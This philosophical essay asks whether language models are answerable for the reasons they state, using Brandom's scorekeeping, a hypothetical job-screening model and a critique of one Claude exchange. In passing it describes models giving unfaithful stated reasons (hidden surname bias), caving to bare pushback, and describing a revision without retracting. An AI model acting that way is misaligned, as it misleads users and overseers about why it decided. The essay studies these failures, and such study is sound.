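# Do Language Models Stay Answerable for the Reasons They State?

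## What it means to answer for a reason

When someone gives a reason, other people may hold them to it by asking what supports it or applying it to a case the speaker had not thought about. A speaker who is open to this treatment is answerable for the reason, which means they must keep it, defend it, accept what follows from it, or withdraw it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give reasons. A model that grades an essay or turns down an insurance claim will usually write out grounds for its answer. People tend to read those grounds as they would a colleague's, and expect them to decide the next case too. Whether models meet that expectation is largely a matter for experiment, but the experiment needs a better standard than crude consistency, because a model that never revised its reasons would meet that standard and be useless.

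The philosopher Robert Brandom offers a better one in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, a chapter of his book *Articulating Reasons*. His approach is called inferentialism because it explains the meaning of a sentence by its place in inferences, that is, by what would justify someone in saying it and what they must then accept if they do.

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. The model receives the advert and the CV of Ms Okafor, who has one year of experience, and recommends rejecting her because "the post requires two years' experience". This is the model's stated reason, the support it gives for an answer in its visible text. It contains the premise (a claim on which the conclusion rests) that two years' experience is a requirement. It also depends on two unwritten premises: that Okafor has less than two years' experience, and that the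 employer should reject people who lack something the post requires. Later that day, the model receives the CV of Mr Lind, who also has one year of experience but went to a famous university.

### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom asks his reader to picture a game played with counters, where each counter is a sentence and playing one is making an assertion. Every player has a score, which at its simplest is the list of sentences that the player is prepared to assert. For anyone to recognise the moves of this game as assertions, he argues, playing one counter must be able to commit the player to others. Someone who asserts that a swatch is red ought to add "the swatch is coloured" to their score. A parrot might make a sound indistinguishable from "the swatch is red", and nobody would take it to have claimed anything, because the parrot has no idea what it would be committing itself to. (Whether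 a language model is in the parrot's position is a separate dispute.)

A commitment in this sense is a standing that a speaker takes on by asserting something. Brandom allows that players can break the rule in particular cases without dropping out of the game, and they remain committed when they do. This makes the notion useful for judging a model, because an observer can work out what the model ought to accept about Lind before looking at what it does in his case.

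When the model wrote its sentence about the post, it openly acknowledged one commitment and took on others without stating them. If the post requires two years and Lind has one, then Lind lacks something the post requires, and given the unwritten rule about such people, the employer should reject him, whether or not he attended a famous university. Brandom calls these consequential commitments, meaning that they follow from what a speaker has said, whether or not the speaker acknowledges them. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane, 2009) gives an example in which Tom asserts that boysenberries are red. Jill believes that whatever is red is coloured, so she lists "boysenberries are colored" among Tom's commitments as well, though he never mentioned it. This is scorekeeping, which every player in Brandom's game does for every other player.

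A requirement is a minimum, so the model's premise does not commit it to shortlisting an applicant with three years. The applicant may fail on other grounds, and a tester would be wrong to count that rejection as an inconsistency.

The other half of the score is entitlement, the right to a commitment. Brandom argues that asking for reasons has a point only if a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Elsewhere he compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009) argues in *Making "Reasons" Explicit* that the comparison fails because an obligation to do something implies permission to do it, whereas commitment to a claim does not imply entitlement to it. A model that had made up the two-year requirement would be committed to rejecting Lind without being entitled to the premise from which the rejection follows.

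Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other, as with "the swatch is red" and "the swatch is green". The two-year premise is incompatible with "experience is optional" and with "six months is enough for this post". Given the facts about Lind, it is also incompatible with "Lind meets every requirement". A speaker can still commit to two incompatible claims, and a model can easily write one in its second paragraph and the other in its ninth, but the speaker loses the right to hold both. In MacFarlane's version, the scorekeeper removes both claims from the list of those the speaker is entitled to, while Laurier reads Brandom as allowing entitlement to at least one of them to survive. The disagreement matters little in the example, because anyone can check the advert.

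Inferences also differ in strength. Some commit a speaker who accepts the premise to the conclusion, while others only entitle the speaker to it. For example, if the post requires two years' experience, that is some reason to think the employer wants a person who can work with little supervision. The model may draw that conclusion, but it isn't committed to it. A fair test therefore counts only consequences of the stronger kind, and the experimenter has to decide which those are. In Brandom's game, as MacFarlane describes it, the score depends on the scorekeeper's own view of what follows from what, so two scorekeepers can disagree about the same speaker. An experimenter who scores a model is also a scorekeeper, and a poor choice of which consequences to count makes the results less reliable.

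### Challenge, defence and retraction

A speaker doesn't have to prove a claim before making it. Wanderer, in *Brandom's Challenges*, describes entitlement as having a "default and challenge structure". Listeners credit a speaker with entitlement unless they have some reason to think otherwise. A successful challenge suspends the entitlement until the speaker defends the claim, either by asserting something from which it follows or by deferring to another person who made it. For the screening model, the first kind of defence could be that all posts at this grade require two years and that this post is at this grade. The second could be deferring to the hiring manager who wrote the advert.

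Wanderer thinks challenges matter more than Brandom suggests. He argues that without the possibility of a challenge, the speaker would have no responsibility to justify the claim, and the claim would lose the authority that lets other people repeat it on the speaker's word. He adds that someone can make a challenge well or badly, so the person who receives it may challenge it in turn. Staying silent in response to a challenge counts as failing to defend the claim, whereas a plain request for reasons implies no doubt about the claim, and a speaker might simply ignore it.

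What counts as a challenge is disputed. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, reads Brandom as counting only assertions that are incompatible with the original claim, and finds this too strict. "How do you know?" and "Is that true?" contradict nothing, but people who ask them expect grounds in reply. A recruiter who writes that the advert lists two years as merely desirable challenges the model under either notion, while one who only asks how the model knows challenges it only under Marsili's wider notion. The wider notion suits the study of chatbots better, because users often reply with only "are you sure?"

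Marsili also distinguishes two kinds of faulty challenge. A redundant challenge asks about something the conversation has already settled. If the model has quoted the line of the advert that sets the requirement, and the recruiter then asks whether there is a requirement, the model has already met its responsibility. An illegitimate challenge demands a defence from someone who was never obliged to give one, such as a speaker who gave a command or made a guess. Had the model written "I would guess that the post calls for about two years", it could fairly answer "How do you know?" by saying that it doesn't. So a tester has to check that the model asserted its premise, because a hedge can turn an assertion into a guess.

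A speaker can also lose and regain entitlement to a claim within one conversation. In an example from Schaefer's *Brandom's Account of Reasoning* (2016), someone who learns that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, gives up the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and may take it up again on learning that Tweety has a jetpack. Schaefer holds that most everyday reasoning allows such recoveries and that Brandom's account does not. Whether or not Schaefer is right about Brandom, a test of language models has to allow for them. For example, the recruiter might produce a newer advert without the requirement, leading the model to withdraw its premise, and then discover that the newer advert was for a different post. A model that then reinstates the premise has behaved well, though it would look unsteady if the test counted changes of position.

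Sometimes a challenge succeeds. Suppose the recruiter shows that the model misread the advert, which lists two years as desirable. The model should then withdraw its premise. MacFarlane explains that disavowing a claim removes it and its consequential commitments from the speaker's list of commitments. The commitment to reject Lind disappears, since it rested on the premise. But the model asserted the rejection of Okafor outright, so that commitment stays on the list, without its former support, until the model takes it back.

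A retraction openly withdraws an earlier claim. The model might write, "I was wrong that the post requires two years' experience; the advert lists it as desirable. That was my reason for rejecting Ms Okafor, so her application needs another look." If the model instead leaves out experience and still recommends rejecting Okafor, now because her cover letter is weak, it has silently replaced the old premise. The new reason may be a good one, but the recruiter cannot tell whether the old premise still stands for the next applicant.

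### Four duties

In Marsili's analysis, an assertion commits the speaker in two ways. The first is accountability, which is liability to social sanctions, such as criticism or a damaged reputation, if the claim turns out to be false. The second is discursive responsibility, which is the duty to respond to legitimate challenges by defending the claim or taking it back. Other speech acts can carry one without the other. Someone at a staff dinner who bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, knowing that they are not, deserves blame but does not have to prove a guess. A competitive debater has to defend an assigned thesis, but nobody blames the debater if it is false. Discursive responsibility is easier to study in a language model because it shows in the conversation itself, whereas it is unclear what a sanction against a program would amount to.

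Put together with Brandom's score, this gives four duties that an experimenter can test.

1. Keep the premise. A commitment stays on the score until the speaker disavows it. Having rejected Okafor for want of two years' experience, the model should not treat experience as optional three messages later if nothing has happened to the premise in between.
2. Defend the premise against bad objections. If the recruiter replies that Okafor seems very pleasant, the model should answer that this has no bearing on what the post requires.
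3. Accept the consequences of the premise. The model should reject Lind too, or else give the premise up.
4. Withdraw the premise openly when someone defeats it. Once the recruiter shows that the advert lists experience as desirable, the model should admit the error and revisit whatever depended on it.

The second duty is stricter than anything in Marsili, who leaves speakers free to defend a claim or retract it as they please. The argument for the stricter version is that a model that gives way to a bare "I don't think that's right" seldom just drops the subject. It writes that the recruiter is correct and that the post has no such requirement. This is a new assertion, incompatible with the old one, and it needs its own support. A bare denial looks like poor support. An objection comes from Brandom's own account of testimony, in which, as Wanderer explains it, an assertion licenses other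 people to repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. The recruiter may well know more about the post than the advert reveals, and then their word is a good reason to yield. Whether an objection is bad depends on who makes it and what they could be expected to know. The cleanest tests of this duty therefore use questions where the user's word carries almost no weight against the evidence, such as arithmetic.

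The third duty is weaker than an order to draw the conclusion. MacFarlane, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, points out that when a claim turns out to have some consequence, the right response may be to disavow the claim instead of accepting the consequence. The logician Restall (2019) interprets logical validity similarly. On his reading, a speaker must not assert all the premises of a valid argument and deny its conclusion, but validity does not determine which of these the speaker should give up.

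Suppose the model reads Lind's CV and is inclined to shortlist him. It must not do so while still maintaining that Okafor is out because the post requires two years' experience. It may reject Lind, or it may shortlist him and concede that two years was never strictly necessary, which removes the stated reason for rejecting Okafor. It may also amend the premise, so that the post requires two years' experience or a degree from a leading university. That is a partial retraction with consequences of its own, because it now matters where Okafor studied. The verdict on Lind therefore proves little by itself. An experimenter who sees the model shortlist him still has to find out whether it kept, dropped or amended the premise.

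### Answerability and faithfulness

Much of the research on the reasons that models give is about faithfulness, which is how accurately a stated reason describes what produced the model's answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with answerability, but a model can have either one without the other.

Suppose Okafor's surname tipped the model towards rejection, and the line about two years' experience played no part. The stated reason is then unfaithful, but the model must still answer for it. The recruiter has read the premise and may apply it to Lind or demand that the model defend it. The model cannot avoid this by admitting that the premise had nothing to do with the verdict, though that admission would be useful. Now suppose the two-year requirement did produce the rejection and the model reported it accurately. A minute later the recruiter writes "hmm, I'm not sure about that", and the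 model abandons the requirement. The model has then failed to answer for its reason, even though it reported that reason faithfully.

MacFarlane noticed that the scorekeeping in Brandom's game doesn't track the grounds on which a player makes a claim, which explains how a player can answer for a reason without having based the claim on it. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can vindicate it by pointing out that it is a Winesap and it is red, even if he never inferred ripeness from those facts and doesn't think they support it. MacFarlane means this as a criticism, since Brandom presents inferring as the key concept of his theory, yet inferring plays no part in the game. But this feature is useful for studying language models, because an observer can check whether a model kept, defended or withdrew a premise by reading the conversation, without first establishing what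 went on inside the model, which is much harder.

The two questions are still related. If the surname caused the model's answer, the model may well shortlist Lind, whose surname is different, and so break the third duty. Such a breach is a reason to suspect that the stated premise never determined the answers, but it is not proof, because a model might rely on the premise in one case and neglect it in the next.

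Neither property guarantees that the model is right. Brandom distinguishes whether a speaker was entitled to a claim from whether the claim is true, and he notes that people can say false things without being to blame. A model that received last year's advert could fulfil all four duties and still turn away the wrong applicants.

### What a model has to go on

A language model writes its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Engineers call this sampling, and it means the same CV with the same instructions can be rejected on one run and shortlisted on the next. A single lapse shows that a model can break a duty, but an experimenter has to run the same case many times to learn how often it does.

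A model may give its reasons before or after its answer. Many current models first write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer, and this text can shape the answer because the model works from it. A reason written after the answer cannot have produced it. The order matters a great deal for faithfulness but less for answerability, because a visible reason commits the model to a premise in either position. However, some products hide the chain of thought from the user or delete it before the next turn. If it is deleted, the model may have to defend reasoning it can no longer consult.

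The model's only record of what it has said is its context, which is all the text it receives when it writes its next reply, including the earlier turns of the conversation. If the discussion of Okafor is still in the context when Lind's CV arrives, the two-year premise is there too. If the recruiter opens a new conversation for Lind, the premise is missing unless the product has a memory feature that stored it and supplies it again. We would expect a human screener who told Okafor on Monday that two years was essential, and waived that requirement for Lind on Tuesday, to explain the difference. It is less clear what to expect of a model whose context on Tuesday contained nothing from Monday.

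## Can a language model be bound by what it says?

A recruiter can tell the screening model that because it rejected Ms Okafor for lacking two years' experience, it must reject Mr Lind as well. Some philosophers think this remark rests on a mistake. They argue that we hold people to claims because they made them, so if a language model cannot make claims, its sentence about the experience requirement commits it to nothing. Brandom ties commitment to assertion, so much of the dispute is about whether a model can assert anything or only produces sentences that look like assertions.

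### What asserting requires

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current models cannot assert. Their argument has five steps.

1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.
2. A model straight from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, produces outputs without a descriptive function.
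3. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, may supply that function if it aims at correct or well-grounded answers.
4. Nobody can sanction a fine-tuned model, however.
5. So neither kind of model can assert.

Most of the disagreement concerns the claim about sanctions. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, the sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility. This counts as a sanction only if listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how far they can trust a chatbot. The chatbot may be sensitive to this, since developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers (which can also teach it to agree with whoever is rating). But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which a bad rating harms it. Harm requires interests, and they suggest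 that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

They support the harm condition with an imagined thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its owners track its credibility and it adjusts to their reports, but it still seems implausible that it asserts the temperature.

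The thermometer example suggests that feedback and adjustment are not enough, but it doesn't show that harm is what's missing. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also cannot defend or explain a reading and has no real understanding of it. They think the verdict would be less obvious if it had those abilities.

The harm condition fits what Marsili calls accountability, because social sanctions work by harming their targets. It is less clear why the condition should apply to discursive responsibility, the duty to defend a claim or take it back. An official on her last day at work, with no reputation left to protect, still owes an answer to "how do you know?" Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still the kind of being that can lose something, and that such duties exist only among beings of that kind. That may be right, but the thermometer example doesn't support it.

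Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also concludes that language models cannot assert, arguing from the ethics of conversation. On his account, a cooperative speaker respects the listener, which means giving proper weight to what the listener wants from the exchange and acting accordingly. Respect within a shared undertaking must be mutual, because anyone who benefits from it without returning it is free-riding. We owe language models no such respect, he argues, so they cannot have any for us and are not cooperative speakers. This rules out assertion in the sense that interests him, which passes on knowledge in a way that requires the ability to cooperate.

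This argument infers what models are like from what we owe them. A critic who thinks that a model does weigh its user's goals could start from that claim instead and reject the rule about reciprocity. The conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because Almotahari deliberately bases his account on ideal, successful assertions, whereas people are answerable in much less friendly conversations. A barrister may hold a hostile witness to every word of their testimony, even though the witness has no wish to help.

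### Proto-assertion, proxies and make-believe

Williams and Bayne want to avoid a flat yes or no. They think we expect people who assert something to defend it, for example, and to retract it if it proves unsupported, which is close to the four duties. They judge that advanced chatbots meet these expectations "to an impressive degree", an empirical claim that a test could overturn. They also take seriously the objections that chatbots may not fully understand their own words or have beliefs and intentions, and that their ability to work out what a listener thinks is brittle at best.

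Williams and Bayne's solution starts from the premise that each capacity behind assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day has some of these capacities in part. It seems wrong to say that she has fully asserted that she went to the zoo, and equally wrong to say that she hasn't asserted it at all. They call this proto-assertion. Chatbots also have some of the capacities in part, though in a different mixture, so they count as proto-asserters too.

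Green and Michel, two philosophers quoted in the paper, doubt that the idea of a partial speech act makes sense. This matters for answerability because the model cannot half-reject Lind. Even if the capacity to assert comes in degrees, we still need an account of what a proto-asserter is bound to do. The example of the toddler gives a partial answer. When a carer tells her "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", the correction has a point because she can learn from it, whether or not she was fully committed to its being a dinosaur.

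A different approach leaves the commitments with people. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking as his proxy, and he is responsible for what she says. This approach suits the screening model quite well. If the employer adopts the model's verdicts as its own, Okafor can demand that the employer defend the two-year requirement.

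The proxy view suits a general-purpose chatbot less well because, as Williams and Bayne point out, nobody clearly vouches for the particular sentences it produces. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's words, and chatbots do more than that. A proxy who is free to speak for someone else makes assertions about what that person thinks, and so needs the capacities that the proxy view was meant to do without.

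In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that sometimes no human is responsible for a chatbot's words. He imagines a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells with a warning that it may need a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon would be responsible if the product were defective, but it is working as advertised. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people, so the owner has a complaint but no person to address it to. Löhr concludes that we must either widen the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't speak and that we have no words for what they do.

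The example depends on the assumption that the assistant keeps learning after the sale, beyond Amazon's control. Many chatbots adapt to a user only through their context, and their trained parameters stay fixed until the company updates them. This makes it easier to hold the company responsible.

Mallory's fictionalism, which Williams and Bayne discuss, offers an alternative to Löhr's two options by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. Users treat the chatbot as a character who can assert things, just as children playing firefighters treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. This view lets us keep the ordinary vocabulary without taking it literally. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. They think the difference is substantive.

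If the exchange were make-believe, the recruiter could still keep track of commitments, since the character in the game is committed to rejecting Lind. But the pretence doesn't ensure that the next output will be in character, because that depends on how the model behaves.

### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

A more radical objection is that models only simulate assertion, however good their conduct. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* makes this case, and Sambrotta (2026) restates and extends it in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. The argument is that speakers understand their sentences only if they follow norms about what those sentences commit them to, and that following a norm takes more than behaving in a way that fits it. Training gives a model statistical regularities about which words go with which. On this view, these regularities can make the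 model's output fit the norms without making the model follow them.

Sambrotta calls a language model's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but no speaker who takes on the commitment. He also denies that they are proto-assertions, because he thinks models do not grasp the norms of inference even partly. In his view, models respond instead to norms about which words occur together.

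The claim that following a norm takes more than fitting it comes from *Making It Explicit* (1994), where Brandom attacks regularism, his term for the attempt to reduce rules to regularities in behaviour. Suppose the screening model has rejected forty applicants, all with less than two years' experience and none from a famous university. Its verdicts fit the rule "reject anyone with less than two years' experience", but they also fit the same rule with an exception for famous universities, and any number of other rules. The model then shortlists Lind, who has less than two years' experience but went to a famous university. This breaks the first rule but not the second. The forty verdicts don't settle which rule was in force, so they don't settle whether the model has made a mistake. If the rule is whatever pattern the model's complete behaviour displays, the pattern includes Lind's case and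 the model cannot make a mistake.

The argument applies equally to a human screener who gave the same forty verdicts. It counts against inferring anyone's commitments from a record of their behaviour, so it cannot by itself show that models differ from people in this respect. Brandom's own response is to look beyond the individual to a social practice in which participants treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. If the screener is bound by a rule and the model is not, the difference must come from their places in that practice or from what goes on inside them.

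Sambrotta traces the difference between a child and a language model partly to upbringing. Adults who correct a child treat the child as having taken on a commitment, whereas engineers who fine-tune a model calibrate it. But a recruiter who tells the model that its verdict on one candidate, Lind, conflicts with its reason for rejecting another, Okafor, treats it much as the adults treat the child. If such treatment is enough to create a commitment, the model has one; otherwise, Sambrotta needs to say what else the child contributes. The statistical character of the training does not settle this, because a description of a human screener's neurons would not mention job requirements either.

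Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, answers more definitely that current models cannot be bound by what they say. On his account, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. People score the text that models produce, but models do no scorekeeping and bear no consequences. He says explicitly that no behaviour could show otherwise, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

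In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton accepts something like this distinction but gives it less weight. Leighton holds that models respond to norms but do not own them. They respond to norms by adjusting and repairing what they have said when challenged, and for Leighton this makes them genuine participants in linguistic practice. Owning norms would mean treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account.

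Other philosophers draw on Brandom's ideas and reach conclusions more favorable to language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think his theory suits these models well because it does not start from intentions or other states of mind. Brandom also distinguishes sapience (the ability to use concepts in reasoning) from sentience (conscious awareness). Simonelli (2026), whom Sambrotta cites, argues in *Sapience without sentience* that a system could be sapient without being sentient. If so, a model could understand what it says without being conscious. It might still have nothing to lose, as Butlin and Viebahn object.

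### Recognising a norm of assertion

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences, and the usual explanation for why they sound odd is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief*, published by Zheng, Cao and colleagues in October 2026, tested whether twelve models detect this oddity and why.

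The researchers built sentences from 200 simple claims such as "the side gate is closed", attributed them to a speaker named Robin, and asked each model whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than a harmless one ("the side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than an outright contradiction. People rank the three in the same order. The researchers then changed the story so that Robin was reading the claim aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment. Because she was no longer asserting that the gate was closed, the models should have accepted Moore's kind of sentence more often, and they did. Acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The rises for the harmless sentence were 15 and 6 points, so the models were not just reacting to the wording.

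The models did less well when the researchers asked both what Robin would say in various situations and which situations she might be in, given what she had said. For example, several models ruled out Robin saying "it is safe, but I don't believe that" about a skywalk when she has evidence that it is safe but believes that it isn't. They then accepted the same situation as an explanation when she did say it. Such mismatches were more common when the models used reasoning. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts in the earlier tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

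This is evidence about whether models recognise a norm, not whether they are bound by it. The models judged Robin's sentences, not their own, and a person can recite the rules of chess and still cheat. People's answers to the two kinds of question might not match perfectly either. Eleven of the twelve models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger proprietary models may differ. The norm also concerns what a speaker believes, while answerability concerns what the speaker does next. The nearest equivalent to Moore's sentence for answerability would be "the post requires two years' experience, but don't hold me to that". A model could judge this absurd and still drop the premise when Lind's CV arrives.

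### What a consistency test can show

If the model rejects Okafor for lack of experience and then shortlists Lind without withdrawing or amending the premise, it may still have been committed to that premise, because on Brandom's account a speaker who breaks a commitment still has it. Consistency wouldn't establish a commitment either. A one-line program that rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience would always be consistent, and nobody thinks it has committed itself to anything. When we judge whether people have kept their commitments, we also assume beforehand that they have them.

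The results matter to some of the theories. Williams and Bayne count defending a claim among the features of assertion that come in degrees, so a model that defended its claims badly would be further from asserting. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, a test might show whether a model is sensitive to its credibility, but not whether losing credibility is bad for it. No test could show whether a model meets Fenoglio's criterion.

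The recruiter has more practical concerns. The first is whether holding the model to its reasons works. If the recruiter points out that the model rejected Okafor for lack of experience, does it then reject Lind, or does it revise the premise and reconsider Okafor? If the recruiter quotes the advert to show that the premise is false, does the model change its verdict or only its wording? The recruiter also needs to know whether the reason is reliable when nobody enforces it. When a colleague says that the post requires two years' experience, we know roughly what to expect with the next fifty CVs, but the same statement from a model is useful in this way only if its later verdicts are consistent with it.

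A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. It might correct every verdict when someone reminds it of the premise but depart from the premise once the reminders stop, so somebody has to check each case. The one-line program has the opposite problem, because its rule predicts everything it does but no argument will change what it does.

Researchers can test for either property without first settling the debate about assertion. A fictionalist, who thinks the commitments belong to a character in a game, needs the results as much as someone who thinks the commitments are real. On the proxy view, the employer has a particular interest in the results, because it may have to defend reasons it did not choose.

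Brandom's objection to regularism is also useful for designing experiments. Forty applicants from ordinary universities cannot distinguish the plain two-year rule from the one with the exception, however consistently the model treats them, but Lind's case can. A test of whether a premise governs a model's answers has to include cases where rival rules would lead to different answers.

### Is the standard too strict for people?

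Human beings hold inconsistent views and miss obvious consequences, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a language model. Harman, whom MacFarlane follows on disavowing claims, sharpened this worry in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that the rules of logic specify what follows from a claim but not what someone should infer from it. If the post requires two years' experience, it follows that the post requires two years' experience or the moon is made of cheese. Drawing the endlessly many consequences like this one would waste mental effort, and other consequences are too remote to spot. People therefore need not believe a claim just because it follows from their beliefs.

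Harman's point is about managing beliefs, whereas the duty to accept consequences limits what a speaker may go on saying to others. The duty applies when someone raises a consequence, as the recruiter does by sending in Lind's CV, so the model need not list everything that follows from the two-year requirement. Even when a consequence is raised, the model may give up the premise instead of accepting it. The complaint is fairer when consequences are remote, because a test that depended on spotting the ninth step of a proof would mostly measure skill at logic. Experimenters therefore do better to use consequences that a competent reader sees at once.

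The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson published in 1965, is harder to deal with. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Her statements, taken together, imply that it contains none. She has asserted all the premises of a valid argument and denied its conclusion, which is exactly what Restall's reading of validity forbids, and yet she seems perfectly sensible. (Chatbot companies print a preface of their own when they warn users that the model can make mistakes.)

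Probability helps explain why she seems sensible. If the book contains 300 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. She is therefore right to trust each statement while doubting that all of them are true.

This excuse helps the screening model very little, because the rejection of Lind follows from only three premises, the stated one and two unwritten ones. If each is 99% likely to be true, and we again assume independence, the probability that all three are true is about 97%, so someone who accepts them has no comparable reason to deny the conclusion. The excuse is stronger when there are more premises. With forty such claims from a long conversation, the chance that at least one is false is about a third, and a tester who combined them all to show that the model is inconsistent would be asking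 too much.

The author also remains answerable for each statement in the book, despite the preface. If a reader shows that the date on page 40 is wrong, the author has to defend the date or withdraw it, and cannot just reply that she said there would be mistakes. In the same way, the model still has to correct its claim about the advert once the recruiter has produced the advert, despite the company's general warning.

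People also lapse, and that affects how we should read a model's score. A model that lapses in a tenth of cases may be more consistent than the person who did the job before, but an employer can find that out only by giving both the same CVs.

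## Conversations scored commitment by commitment

The most direct way to apply Brandom's standard to a language model is to read a conversation and record, turn by turn, what the model has committed itself to and what it has taken back. Muhammad did this with one short exchange in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then pressed it twice on its answer.

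### One exchange about AI companions

Muhammad reads four commitments out of the first answer.

1. Adults should in general be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
2. AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" and help people who are isolated or socially anxious.
3. They also carry risks, including psychological dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
4. A ban would be disproportionate, and governments should regulate the products instead, for example with age limits and safeguards.

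The claims about freedom and comfort support Claude's position against a ban. The risks are a reason for a ban, but Claude treated them as manageable through regulation. If someone undermined the claim about comfort, the case against a ban would depend more on freedom of choice.

The second prompt asked Claude to reconsider its position using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Muhammad takes the idea from Brandom's discussion of "Boche", an old insult for Germans. Anyone who uses the word commits to the inference that Germans are cruel, whether or not they would defend it. Claude adopted the new terms, agreed that manipulative targeting exploits lonely people, and kept its conclusion. It added that social media and dating apps raise similar worries and that we regulate them without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies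 steer lonely people for profit, Claude's appeal to free choice is weaker. Claude did not revise that appeal or explain why exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban.

Claude probably did not break a commitment here. Muhammad says only that such considerations *can* support a ban, so they entitle Claude to favour one without committing it to. Many governments regulate gambling, which profits from addiction, without banning it. Claude would have owed an explanation if someone had challenged the comparison with social media, but the next prompt was about something else.

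In that third prompt, Claude had to suppose that long-term studies show AI companions significantly increasing social withdrawal and worsening mental health, and say whether this conflicted with the claim about genuine comfort. Claude answered that such evidence would "directly contradict those benefits". It pointed out that governments already ban certain drugs and unsafe medical devices, and said that its opposition to a ban would "substantially weaken" if the harm were severe and widespread with nothing to offset it. It added that the harm might fall mainly on vulnerable users and that a ban might create a black market.

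Muhammad judges that Claude described a revision without making it. Claude made its conclusion conditional (a ban may be justified if the harms are serious, widespread and impossible to mitigate), but it never said in its own voice that its claim about comfort had been false. The reader had to work out whether Claude still held that premise.

This verdict depends on whether the evidence was presented or only stipulated. Suppose the recruiter had said to the screening model, "Imagine that the advert lists two years' experience as merely desirable." The model would have been right to answer that its reason for rejecting Ms Okafor would then fail, but wrong to say that it had failed. If the recruiter had produced the advert, the same conditional answer would have been evasive. Muhammad only stipulated his studies, so his exchange is more like the first case. He accepts that caution is reasonable,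 but complains that Claude used it to avoid the claim that would have defeated its premise. Yet Claude would have needed grounds for that claim too, and it had only the prompt to go on.

The studies may not contradict the premise, either. Someone can get real comfort from a drink every evening and still be worse off after ten years. But Claude accepted that the two conflicted, so it had at least committed itself to giving up its claim about the benefits if the studies turned out to be real. A fourth prompt containing a real study could have tested whether it kept that commitment. Muhammad's example of a good human reply favours a ban, but Claude could have given up the claim without favouring one, because the argument from freedom would still have stood.

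This is a single case in a student journal, with one model and one reader. Muhammad calls the test narrow but draws a general conclusion about current language models' explanations. Muhammad answers the objection that people hedge in the same way by saying that people belong to a practice in which they can be held to their words later. If that is the difference, Claude would have fallen short even with a perfect retraction, and its actual replies matter less to the argument than they seem to.

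### Commitment stores

Speakers don't label their moves in ordinary prose, so Muhammad had to judge whether Claude had retracted anything. Formal dialogue games make the moves explicit. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) traces the modern study of these games to the philosopher Charles Hamblin and reviews those in which participants try to settle a disagreement. Each participant has a commitment store, a list of the claims they have publicly accepted and not withdrawn. The list is separate from what they believe, so a defendant who knows he is guilty may still be committed to the claim that he is innocent.

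A speaker who claims or concedes something adds it to their own commitment store, and a speaker who gives reasons adds those too. Retracting a claim removes it. Asking "why?" doesn't change either speaker's store. The table applies these basic rules to Prakken's example, in which Paul tells Olga that his car is safe.

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store |
|---|---|---|
| Paul claims that his car is safe | + safe | |
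| Olga asks why | | |
| Paul gives the reason that it has an airbag | + airbag | |
| Olga concedes the airbag but claims that the car is not safe | | + airbag, + not safe |
| Paul asks why not | | |
| Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause | | + reports |
| Paul concedes the reports but objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology | + reports, + newspapers unreliable | |
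| Olga gives another reason, the car's high top speed | | + high top speed |
| Paul retracts his claim that the car is safe | − safe | |

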